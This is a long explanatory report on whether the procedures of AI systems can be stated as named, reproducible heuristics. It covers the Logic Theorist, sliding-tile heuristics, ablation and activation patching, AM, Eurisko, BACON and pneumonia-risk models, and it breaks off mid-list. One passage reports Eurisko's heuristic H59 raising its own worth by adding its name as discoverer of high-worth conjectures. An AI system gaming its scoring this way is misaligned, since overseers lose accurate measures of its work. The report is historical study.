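# Can the Procedures of Trained AI Systems Be Described as Named, Reproducible Heuristics?

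## What a heuristic is, and what it takes to reproduce one

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for solving problems, such as "If you lose something, look first where you last used it." It pairs a condition with an action, and it usually works but is not guaranteed to. An algorithm here means a fixed sequence of steps, such as long addition, that gives the correct answer on every input of its kind.

Early AI programs used heuristics that their programmers had written down, so anyone with the listing could in principle run the same rules again. Most AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which acquire their procedures in training without anyone writing them down. Researchers have tried to recover these procedures in a form that a second person can check and apply. Their success varies considerably from system to system, which matters to anyone who relies on a system that somebody else built.

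### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956, and some historians regard it as the first AI program. It searched for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "implies". The theorems it tried to prove came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logical axioms.

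The program works backwards from the formula it has to prove. It first tries substitution, which means looking for an axiom or a known theorem that becomes the goal when other expressions replace its variables. If that fails, it tries detachment. To prove *q*, it looks for a known theorem of the form "*p* implies *q*" and makes *p* its new goal. Chaining applies to goals that are themselves implications. To prove "*p* implies *r*", the program looks for a known theorem of the form "*p* implies *q*" and then tries to prove "*q* implies *r*", or it looks for a known "*q* implies *r*" and tries to prove "*p* implies *q*".

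Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, ran a 1963 version of the program, which gives a short proof of theorem 2.01, "if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*". The program picks the axiom "(A or A) implies A" and replaces A with not-*p*, which gives "(not-*p* or not-*p*) implies not-*p*". *Principia* defines "*p* implies *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", so the part in parentheses means "*p* implies not-*p*", and the whole formula is the theorem.

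Detachment fits the definition of a heuristic. It has a condition (a known theorem ends in the goal) and an action (try to prove the theorem's first half), and nothing ensures that the new goal is provable or even easier than the old one. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1957) reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. There is an algorithm for the related question of whether a formula is valid. It writes out every combination of true and false for the formula's variables and checks each one. This truth table always gives the right answer, but it doubles in length with each added variable and doesn't produce a proof from the axioms.

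A rule can be fallible and still perfectly reproducible. The Logic Theorist's code has no guarantee of success at its task, but it is a fixed procedure, and a computer will repeat it identically every time, including on the inputs where it fails.

The first people to carry out these rules were Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students, who each held a card with one component of the program on it. Moews and Shrager (2026), in a later paper that shares the title *Executable Archaeology* with Shrager's, describe what happened when Moews ran the 1956 listing on a machine, most likely for the first time. The listing has only about 300 instructions, but several operations were undefined. The substitution routine would try to replace a variable with an expression containing that same variable, and then loop forever. The program could report that a proof existed but could not print it.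 After repairs, and with a cap of 50 substitution attempts per theorem, the 1956 code proved 40 of the 52. The 1957 program had stopped at time and space limits that Moews and Shrager could not find in print, so nobody can repeat its famous run of 38 proofs under the original conditions from the paper alone.

The 1963 version of the Logic Theorist produces a proof of theorem 2.13, "*p* or not-not-not-*p*", although Newell, Shaw and Simon had explained in 1957 that the program could not prove it. Moews and Shrager traced the proof to a faulty chaining rule. Given "*q* C *r*" and "*r* implies *s*", the code derives "*q* C *s*" for any connective C. This step is sound when C is "or", as it is in 2.13. It fails when C is "if and only if", because the premises are true and the conclusion false if *q* and *r* are false and *s* is true. A forecast of the 1963 program's behaviour based on the 1957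 description would therefore have been wrong about this theorem.

The fault was also hard to see. In his earlier run, Shrager had obtained proofs for 16 of 23 theorems, including 2.13, and judged the results consistent with the original program's known behaviour. He had noted that a heuristic program is supposed to explore and backtrack, so correct backtracking looks much like backtracking caused by a bug. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that someone has reproduced a heuristic, and the results have to be compared with the original's case by case.

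### A heuristic that anyone can recompute

Sliding-tile puzzles are a smaller example, in which the heuristic is a formula. The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three frame with eight numbered tiles and one blank square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank, and the task is to reach a given arrangement, preferably in few moves. According to *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions* (2014), the puzzle has 181,440 reachable arrangements, few enough for a computer to check them all. The four-by-four version has about 10 trillion, so a program needs a way to tell promising positions from poor ones.

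The classic way is the Manhattan distance. For each tile, count the rows and columns between where it stands and where it belongs, then add up the counts:

$$h(s)=\sum_{t=1}^{8}\left(|r_t-r_t^{*}|+|c_t-c_t^{*}|\right)$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the row and column of tile $t$ in position $s$, and the starred values are its row and column in the goal. The blank does not count. Dhesi, in *Solving the 8-Puzzle using A\* Heuristic Search*, a set of course slides, scores this position:

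```
start        goal
7 2 4        _ 1 2
5 _ 6        3 4 5
8 3 1        6 7 8
```

| Tile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares from its goal | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

Tile 1, for instance, is in the bottom right corner and belongs in the middle of the top row, two rows up and one column to the left, so its distance is 3. Anyone who adds up the distances for all eight tiles gets 18.

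The distance sum estimates how many moves remain, and it is never too high. *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (Felner, Korf and Hanan, 2011) explains that every move shifts one tile by one square, so no solution can be shorter than the sum. The sum would be exact if tiles could slide over one another. Because they can't, it is sometimes too low. If tiles 1 and 2 are both in their goal row but in the wrong order, for example, one of them has to leave the row and come back, which adds two moves that the sum misses. An estimate that never exceeds the true number of moves is called "admissible". With an admissible estimate, search methods such as A\*, which extends the path with the lowest total of moves made and moves estimated, are certain to find a shortest solution. That guarantee applies to the search as a whole, and the distance sum on its own is still a rule of thumb for how many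 moves remain.

The estimate can be turned into a rule of action, which is to slide the tile that leaves the lowest sum. Four tiles border the blank. Sliding tile 3, 5 or 6 lowers the sum to 17, and sliding tile 2 raises it to 19. The rule excludes tile 2 but leaves a three-way tie, so a person who wants to reproduce a particular program's moves needs to know how that program breaks ties, as well as the heuristic's name and formula.

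An observer who sees only the moves also may not be able to tell which heuristic produced them. Another heuristic on Dhesi's slides counts the tiles that are out of place. In this position all eight are, and they remain so after any of the four moves, so the count does not favour any move. If the program slides tile 5, it could be following either rule. Sliding tile 2 would at least rule out choosing by lowest distance sum.

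### What training leaves behind

A neural network is made of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer works on the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output.

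Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture, which fixes how the neurons connect; a set of examples; an objective, which measures how badly the network does on them; and a learning rule such as

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $L$ for the objective. For each weight, the gradient $\nabla L$ gives how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The rule moves the weights a little in the direction opposite the gradient, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step many times.

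Nothing in the formula pairs a condition with an action. People write the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and training produces, as a by-product, the procedure the finished network uses to get from input to answer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field that tries to work out such procedures, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that developers don't need to understand the mechanisms their systems have learned, and almost never do.

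Simon and colleagues attribute the obstacle to the network's complexity rather than to opacity. An experimenter can record every weight and every activation, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the network again and get the same behaviour. But the copy doesn't describe the network's procedures, because a file of billions of weights isn't divided into named methods as the Logic Theorist's listing was.

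Dividing a network into obvious parts, such as single neurons, does not help much either. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share them. Researchers also cannot simply guess the rules from how people do the task. The review describes some image classifiers that recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. No programmer wrote the rule "if there are fingers round it, it is a fish", but it is a heuristic, and it works on most holiday photographs.

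### Circuits, ablation and patching in a network of three neurons

Researchers look for such rules by finding the parts that do the work and then interfering with them. A toy network, invented for the purpose, is enough to show how. It takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, neither of them negative, and has three neurons:

- N1 computes *a* − *b*, with zero in place of any negative result
- N2 passes on *b*
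- N3 computes *a* + *b*

The output adds N1 and N2 and gives N3 a weight of zero. On the inputs 7 and 3, the activations are 4, 3 and 10, and the output is 7. On 2 and 5, they are 0, 5 and 7, and the output is 5. The network outputs the larger of its two inputs. Nine weights, none of them labeled "larger", determine this behavior: 1 and −1 for N1, 0 and 1 for N2, 1 and 1 for N3, and 1, 1 and 0 for the output.

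A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that together carry out one task. A researcher can find the circuit here by ablating the neurons one at a time, which means setting each one's activation to zero. (In large networks, researchers often set a part to its average value instead, because it may never be zero in ordinary use.) With inputs 7 and 3, ablating N3 leaves the output at 7, while ablating N1 lowers it to 3 and ablating N2 lowers it to 4. So N1 and N2 form the circuit, and N3 is not part of it, even though N3 has the highest activation of the three. With inputs 2 and 5, ablating N1 changes nothing, because its activation is already zero. A researcher who tested only that pair would have wrongly excluded N1 from the circuit.

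Ablation shows that N1 matters when *a* is the larger number, but not whether N1 is a yes-or-no signal that *a* is larger or carries the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*. Activation patching can distinguish the two by replacing a part's activation during one run with its activation from a run on another input, to see how the output changes. On inputs 9 and 1, N1 has activation 8. Suppose we substitute that 8 during a run on 7 and 3. If N1 is a yes-or-no signal, the output should stay at 7, since the signal is "yes" in both runs. If N1 carries the excess, the output should be 3 + 8 = 11. The output is 11, which is good evidence that N1 carries the excess, because 11 is the right answer to neither problem and would be hard to predict without understanding the mechanism.

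### What a system computes, by what steps, and in which parts

"The network gives the larger number" and "N1 carries the excess" are both true of the toy network, but they answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of description for any system that processes information. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues recommends this scheme to researchers studying neural networks and illustrates it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it follows a series of steps on some representation of the numbers. For example, it might add decimal digits column by column, starting with the lowest and carrying when a column's sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or a chip.

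Two systems can match at one level and differ at another. When Simon's family acted out the Logic Theorist with cards and Moews ran it on a modern computer, the steps were much the same but the parts had nothing in common. A second toy network could find the larger number by taking the positive part of *b* − *a* and adding *a*. Its outputs would match the first network's on every input, so comparing their outputs would not tell them apart, but ablation would. On inputs 7 and 3, switching off the neuron for the difference leaves the second network's output at 7, while the first network's drops to 3.

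A heuristic describes the steps a system takes, so it belongs to the algorithmic level. Reporting that a network adds correctly, or that certain neurons are active during addition, does not identify those steps. He et al. ask that every study make clear which level its main claim concerns. They find that research on neural networks has concentrated on implementation, with some work beginning on algorithms.

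### Five tests for a description

This report applies five tests to the cases that follow. The tests are specific to this report, though most of their content is old. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) already required a theory to predict a problem solver's performance and to explain which processes it uses and which mechanisms perform them. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical end.

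An invented case shows how the tests differ. An office uses a trained network to sort letters into urgent and routine. A team studies the network and proposes the rule that it marks a letter urgent if the letter contains the word "today".

A description passes the naming test if it states a condition and an action, in words or code, that a second person can apply. This one passes, and a clerk could use it within a minute. "The network is sensitive to the tone of a letter" would fail, because two clerks would apply it differently.

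For the prediction test, the team applies the rule to fresh inputs and compares the results with the network's own outputs, whether or not those outputs are right. If the network wrongly marks "nothing is due today" as urgent, the rule has to make the same mistake. Say the office collects 1,000 new letters. The word occurs in 300 of them, and the network marks 294 of those urgent. Where its condition holds, the rule agrees with the network 98 per cent of the time. (Work on rule extraction has a measure of this kind, fidelity: the share of inputs on which a rule set gives the model's own output.)

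Then the team runs the intervention test, which changes the part of the network that supposedly carries the rule. The team finds a neuron that is active whenever "today" appears, ablates it and runs the letters again. If the rule were right, most of the 294 letters should now be classified as routine, but 290 are still classified as urgent. The rule predicted well because people who write "today" in this made-up office nearly always add an exclamation mark, and the network's output depends on the mark.

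Coverage is the share of the system's behaviour on the task that the description accounts for. The network also marked 200 of the other 700 letters urgent, so the rule accounts for at most 294 of its 494 urgent verdicts, about three fifths. A description can also pass on intervention but fail on coverage. For example, "If the letter comes from the tax office, mark it urgent" might hold up under every ablation but apply to only five letters in a thousand.

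In the agreement test, a second team studies the same network without seeing the first team's answer. It proposes the rule "if there is an exclamation mark, mark the letter urgent". The two rules give almost the same verdicts on ordinary letters, and only letters with one feature but not the other can distinguish them. The observer had the same difficulty with the sliding tiles. If both rules had also passed the intervention test, the disagreement would be much harder to explain away.

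None of the tests has a natural pass mark. Agreeing with the network in 98 of 100 cases may be enough for sorting mail but far too little for setting drug doses.

An audit is an examination of a system by someone who did not build it, whose findings another examiner can check. It therefore requires naming, because the other examiner needs something definite to apply, and prediction, because otherwise the finding might describe some other system. The remaining tests matter once somebody acts on the result. Suppose an auditor stops at prediction and certifies the "today" rule. The office tells its correspondents to write "today" when a matter is pressing, they do so in calm sentences with full stops, and their letters go to the routine pile. If someone complains about one of the 200 urgent verdicts that the rule does not cover, the auditor cannot explain it. If every auditor returns with a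 different rule, the system's owner can choose the most flattering one.

Moews and Shrager's work on the Logic Theorist comes close to an audit in this sense. They did not build the program, and they published their interpreters and the repaired 1956 source, so others can repeat the runs. They could also identify the faulty chaining rule behind the proof of 2.13 and explain when and why it goes wrong, because they could read the rule in the listing.

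## AM, Eurisko and BACON: programs whose heuristics were written down

The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems that people had chosen for it. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM (for Automated Mathematician) to find mathematical ideas worth studying. It started from concepts in set theory, such as sets, lists and equality, and went on to define numbers, multiplication and primes. Lenat printed its heuristics in English in his thesis, but people who tried to check AM's procedures by reading them found gaps.

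### How AM chose its work

AM stored each concept as a record with slots, which Lenat called facets. The record for set union, for instance, had slots for its definition, algorithms that compute it, examples, and the kinds of object it takes and returns. Another slot held the concept's worth, a number between 0 and 1000. Many slots started empty, and much of AM's work was filling them in.

AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". It took the task at the top, gathered the heuristic rules that applied to it, and ran them until the task's share of time or memory ran out. Then it took the next task. Lenat later counted 243 heuristic rules in AM.

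*Heuristic Rules* (1978), a chapter of the thesis, describes each of AM's rules as a condition and a list of actions. The condition is a series of tests, each of which must finish within a tenth of a second without changing anything. The actions can only add a task to the agenda, create a new concept, or change an entry in a slot.

A rule that proposes a task also supplies a reason for it and a rating for that reason. AM combines the ratings into a priority:

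$$\text{priority}=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i R_i^2}}{1000}\right)\times\left(0.2\,W_A+0.3\,W_F+0.5\,W_C\right)$$

Here the $R_i$ are the ratings of the reasons, and $W_A$, $W_F$ and $W_C$ are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept. Suppose the task "check examples of primes" has four reasons, with ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 648, so the first factor is 0.648. If checking has a worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and primes 800, the second factor is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The priority is 408, so AM allots the task about 41 seconds of computing time.

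Anyone can redo this sum, but most of the numbers in it come from Lenat, who wrote each of the small formulas that rate the reasons and set the worth of every action and slot by hand. He called the priority formula an ad hoc guess that he had never needed to change, and concluded from experiments that its exact form hardly matters. Users could also redirect AM, which printed its top few tasks and let them interrupt to choose a different one.

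### A rule that led to prime numbers

In shortened form, one of the rules for creating concepts is:

> If the task is to find examples of an operation F, AM has over 100 inputs and has found over 10 different outputs, and some output b is an extreme case of its kind, then create a concept for the inputs that F turns into b.

AM applied this rule while working on Divisors-of, the operation that returns the set of a number's divisors. (For 6, the set is {1, 2, 3, 6}.) It had far more than 100 examples of numbers and had found more than ten different sets of divisors. AM treated sets with zero, one, two or three members as extreme, and some of the sets it had found were this small. The condition therefore held, and the rule created four concepts at once.

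No number has zero divisors and only the number 1 has exactly one, so those two cases are of little interest. The numbers with three divisors are the squares of primes, such as 4 and 9. The numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, a concept AM called "Divisors-of-Inverse-of-Doubleton" and gave a worth of 100.

The rule does not mention numbers, so AM could also apply it to sets. When AM was finding examples of set intersection, some pairs of sets gave the empty set, and AM used the rule to define the concept of disjoint sets, which have no members in common. The rule passes the naming test because a person with AM's list of extreme cases can apply it to any operation by hand.

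This rule may not have been the one that led AM to the primes. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Ken Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM at MIT, credits a different heuristic, which defines the overlap of two concepts whenever some but not all examples of one are also examples of the other. By his account, AM found that some factorisations of numbers are pairs, defined the set of factorisations that are pairs, and then checked which numbers factor in this way. The two accounts may describe different runs, or different stages of one run. To predict when AM would reach the primes, one would have to know which account is right.

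### From equal lists to numbers

AM had to define numbers before it could define primes, and it developed the concept of number from lists. One heuristic proposes a looser version of any test that objects rarely pass. In Lenat's illustration, AM tests 244 random pairs of lists for equality, and only two pairs pass. The ratio of successes to failures, 2 to 242, is below the rule's limit of 0.05, so the rule adds the task "fill in generalisations of list equality" to the agenda, with a reason rated at 3 × 242/2 = 363.

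Lenat varied the limit and found that it could be anything from 0.01 to 0.25 with virtually no change in AM's behaviour. This early intervention test is useful to anybody who wants to rebuild the program, because they don't have to get the number exactly right.

One of the looser versions that AM found was "has the same size as". A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for a standard form for lists, meaning a function that turns two lists into equal lists exactly when they have the same size. The function it produced replaces every element with the symbol T, so (a, b, c), (x, y, z) and every other list of three elements become (T, T, T). This gave AM a class of lists containing only Ts, with one list for each size. Lenat named the class "Numbers".

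Haase argues that the new objects seemed to represent quantity partly because of their name. Inside the program they were still collections of Ts, and Lenat made the connection to quantity. Haase also points out that AM used CANONIZE only once. The English description makes the heuristic sound like a general method for finding abstractions, so a reader would wrongly expect it to fire again later. The code could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as adding or reordering elements, and the collections of Ts it produced had no structure left for it to work on.

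### Checking the account against the program

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) compared Lenat's published account of AM with the results he claimed for it. They found the program's performance impressive and its techniques obscure. They worried that, in AI research generally, when a researcher writes a large program and then a separate account of how it works, the account may not match the program in detail. They argue in their introduction that the program nevertheless makes the written theory more credible, so nobody examines the theory in other ways.

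Ritchie and Hanna specifically complained about places where a reader couldn't tell what the program did. For example, they could not establish how the code handled the thesis's "Suggest" rules, which propose new tasks. Lenat replied that he had kept these rules in one long list, and that AM ran all of them whenever the priority of the top task fell below a slowly varying threshold. He also admitted that the rules' place in the program had changed from month to month.

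Another puzzle was how a rule's condition could begin with "After trying to...", since that depends on what other rules have already done. Lenat explained that AM ran the relevant rules in order, then ran them all a second time, and kept a detailed trace that the rules could use. Ritchie and Hanna also found misleading headings in the appendix that lists the rules.

The number of rules was also uncertain. Lenat had often coded several related rules as one, so the 243 rules in English corresponded to about 150 in the program, some of them very big. This complicates the intervention test, because a researcher who wanted to switch off a single rule and see what AM lost would sometimes have found no separate piece of code for it.

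Lenat agreed with the critique's general lesson but wished that its example had been someone else's program. He said the critics had guessed the right answers to most of their smaller questions, and he took this as evidence that his thesis wasn't too sloppy. He thought the thesis described AM's control loop correctly but gave too little detail about some of the rules.

A careful reader can often repair an unclear sentence, as Ritchie and Hanna did, but detail that Lenat left out of a rule is harder to restore because the printed rule can still look complete. The reader can find the omission only by seeing the program do something that the printed rule would not have produced, which requires a full record of a run or the program itself.

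Haase built a first version of his own discovery program, Cyrano, almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko. The descriptions were therefore good enough to build from, but this doesn't show that two people who built from them would get programs that make the same discoveries in the same order.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said AM succeeded in its behaviour but failed in its method, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase was more favourable, and thought Lenat's later papers were unusual in a field where projects normally "lie" after brief attention. Both have a point, since most of the follow-up came from Lenat, who wrote AM.

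### The part of AM that was not in the rules

The journal issue that carried Ritchie and Hanna's critique also had a paper by Lenat and John Seely Brown on why AM had succeeded. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), stress the role of representation, meaning the form in which a program stores its concepts. For AM, that form came from the programming language. Lenat wrote AM in Lisp, and it stored the definition of each concept as a short Lisp program that returns true or false. In simplified notation, the definition of "set of sets" is:

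```
(LAMBDA (s) (AND (is-set s) (EVERY s is-set)))
```

This checks that *s* is a set and that every member of *s* is a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in both places. The result is a working definition of "list of lists", which is also a sensible mathematical concept.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), a paper on AM's successor, concludes that AM was really exploring a space of small Lisp programs. AM did well because Lisp expresses elementary mathematics so briefly that a small edit to one useful definition often yields another. Lenat concedes that this makes AM's success look more like a fluke. As a run went on, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits seldom produced anything useful.

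This is a serious problem for explaining AM by its list of rules. Someone could have all 243 rules, correctly worded, and still lack what made them productive. If that person stored the concepts in a less suitable notation, the same rules would presumably lead to far fewer discoveries.

For the later program, Lenat worked with Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon to condense the mathematical heuristics to 50, which covered most of AM's 243. The program duplicated many of AM's results with these 50. Two lists of very different lengths can therefore lead to many of the same discoveries, so we can't tell from the discoveries alone which list a program used.

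### Eurisko and its editable heuristics

Lenat believed AM had stalled because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. In 1976 he conceived a successor, Eurisko, that would find them. Eurisko stored each heuristic as a concept with its own slots, so heuristics could inspect, copy and alter other heuristics the same way they altered concepts about sets.

For years this produced almost nothing useful. A heuristic had one slot for its condition and one for its actions, each filled with a large block of code, and editing these blocks nearly always made the heuristic worse. Lenat gradually split the two slots into dozens of narrower ones. For example, many heuristics printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot for final messages and moved the printing code there. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce workable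 heuristics.

For example, a heuristic that Lenat labels H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with a record of success. Eurisko therefore copied H12, replacing AND with OR in the quick test of whether the rule might be relevant. The copy passed this test much more often than H12 but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of those that survived forbids replacing AND with OR in the condition of a heuristic.

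Another new heuristic, H59, quickly rose to a worth of 999, close to the maximum, and Lenat could not at first see why. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The score did not show this, but Lenat could discover it by watching H59 run because it was an explicit rule. Afterwards he set aside a small part of the code that no heuristic could modify.

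### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known result comes from a science fiction wargame called Traveller. Players in its tournament had a trillion credits to design and build a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts from the game to Eurisko by hand and gave it a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships.

Eurisko then changed the design, simulated a battle between two fleets, and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It framed several general rules that would each have favoured the winning design, and tested them against the records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The rules that passed these tests then restricted the next round of changes. One very general rule it found was to choose a solution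 that is nearly, but not quite, extreme.

Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. Most of them were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 5 of the enemy's 20, and after five exchanges the enemy had none left. Eurisko won the tournament, and the organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used. In 1982 it won again with very fast ships that had no armour.

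Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he understood and liked. He puts the total at 1,300 hours, or about a hundred rounds of pruning at that rate. He credits himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, and adds that neither could have won alone. He says the program produced all the innovative designs, while he recognised the importance of some of them and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

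The 60/40 split is Lenat's own estimate, and he did not test it by running the program without his pruning. To reproduce the result, another person would need the code, the starting fleet, and a record of which heuristics Lenat removed each morning and which he promoted. Chance also played a part, because the first changes to the fleet were random.

Some of Eurisko's heuristics were right for the wrong reason. In the simulations, ships with energy guns kept losing, mainly because the other side could buy enough armour to be immune to them. Energy guns also cannot hit at one of the ranges, and Eurisko instead derived a rule against buying many weapons with that limitation. Lenat considered it a good heuristic anyway. As an explanation of the defeats, it has the same fault as the "today" rule for sorting letters, and simulated battles against ships without armour would have exposed that fault.

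### The source code comes back

For decades hardly anyone could compare the papers with the programs. Lenat guarded Eurisko's source code, and in later years he said he had not kept a copy of AM or Eurisko. In November 2023 a programmer who had been reading Lenat's thesis noticed a passage listing the files to take if one wanted to "steal" AM. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a search for the file names led to SAILDART, an archive of the computer system Lenat had used at Stanford. His files there, which had been behind a password until his death, included AM, Eurisko and material on Traveller.

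Even with this find, it is unclear which version of AM produced the published results. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the same programmer, writing as white-flame, warns that one of the main files is much newer than the others, so a working copy might need an older version from the archive. Another file named in the thesis had since been split in two. AM also ran on the January 1975 release of Interlisp, a dialect of Lisp, on a computer that is now obsolete.

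In 2024 a user called seveno4 got Eurisko to run in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Interlisp dialect, and White_Flame reports that it took "almost no changes". The instructions by seveno4 in *EURISKO* explain how to compile, load and start the program, but list no discoveries to compare with those in Lenat's papers. The rerun therefore confirms that other people can run Eurisko, which Ritchie and Hanna could not take for granted in 1984. It doesn't show whether Eurisko, starting from the same concepts and with nobody pruning, would arrive at anything like the 1981 fleet, though an experiment could now test this.

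### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON is a much smaller discovery program, and a reader can carry out its central procedure on paper. Pat Langley began it at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. It takes a table of measurements and looks for a law that connects the columns. Its core is three heuristics:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that it is constant.
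- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one quantity rises while another falls, compute their product.

The textbook example uses three invented planets. *D* is a planet's distance from the sun, and *P* is the time it takes to orbit the sun.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
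| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Distance and period rise together, so BACON computes *D*/*P*, which falls from 1 to 0.33. Since *D* rises while *D*/*P* falls, BACON multiplies them and gets *D*²/*P*, with the values 1, 2 and 3. This quantity rises while *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies those two. The result, *D*³/*P*², is 1 for every planet, so the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's third law.

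Like the sliding-tile rule, the rules leave some choices open, such as whether to begin with *D*/*P* or *P*/*D*. Starting with *P*/*D* gives 1, 2 and 3. Dividing that by *D*, which also rises, gives 1, 0.5 and 0.33. The product of these two columns is *P*²/*D*³, which is again 1 for every planet and is the same law inverted. A second person may therefore take different steps from BACON's and still agree with its answer. To match the steps as well, they need only know the order in which the program tries the pairs.

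People steered BACON too, but openly and before the run. They chose to give it distances and periods rather than, say, the colours of the planets, and they decided how close to constant a column of real measurements has to be. A description of the method can state each choice in a sentence, but both choices limit what the program can find. Similarly, Lenat (1983) argues in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that a program that can experiment only in a simulated Newtonian world will never get beyond Newtonian mechanics. He also cautions that it is only an assumption, made by both BACON and AM, that the same pattern-spotting rules will work in nearly any subject.

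### Rules from laboratory data

Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the same period, produced rules as its output. It grew out of DENDRAL, which used chemists' knowledge to work out the structure of molecules, partly from the data of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and measures the masses of the fragments. Given molecules of known structure and their mass spectra, Meta-DENDRAL searched for rules about which bonds break. A typical rule has the form "if a bond has these atoms around it, it will break". In 1976 a chemistry journal published some of the rules it found for a family of steroids.

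Such rules describe molecules, and a chemist can test them on a new compound without knowing anything about the program that found them. A Traveller player can check Eurisko's fleet against the rulebook, and anyone can run the code produced by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two discovery systems of the 2020s. Repeating a search requires more information than checking its result. Repeating AM's search would require the details that the thesis leaves out of some rules, and repeating Eurisko's would require a record of what Lenat deleted each morning.

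## Pneumonia risk: rules extracted from a trained model's answers

Bruce Buchanan, one of the developers of Meta-DENDRAL, later worked with colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh on another program that learns if-then rules from data. In the 1990s they ran it on the records of pneumonia patients, and other members of the project trained a neural network on the same records. One of the rules the program learned would have been dangerous to act on. The team decided not to use the neural network on patients because it probably contained the same rule and might contain other dangerous ones that nobody could read.

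### Choosing patients to treat at home

Most people with pneumonia survive, and treatment at home costs far less than a hospital bed. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues wanted to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, with 46 findings for each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. About 11% died in hospital. The team trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

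One model was logistic regression, the standard method in medicine, which multiplies each finding by a weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability. The other was a neural network with eight neurons between its inputs and its output, and about 600 weights. According to the paper, it is difficult to see what such a network has learned, or to add medical knowledge that is missing from the data.

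To compare the models, the team counted deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Among the safest 30% or so, fewer than 1.5% had died, for every model. When the share of patients selected was between 10% and 60%, the death rates for any two models differed by at most one percentage point. The team estimated that a future study would need at least 27,000 patients, and in some comparisons over two million, to show a real difference between logistic regression and another model.

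*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) nevertheless calls neural networks, which Rich Caruana had worked on in the project in the 1990s, the project's most accurate models. It uses a different measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On these records, it reports an AUC about 0.02 higher for the networks than for logistic regression. It also refers to networks trained to predict several outcomes at once, whereas the network in the 1997 paper predicted only death. The two accounts are compatible, but the networks' advantage was small on either measure.

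### "Asthma lowers the risk"

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe the rule learner. Two of its rules were:

- If the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk.
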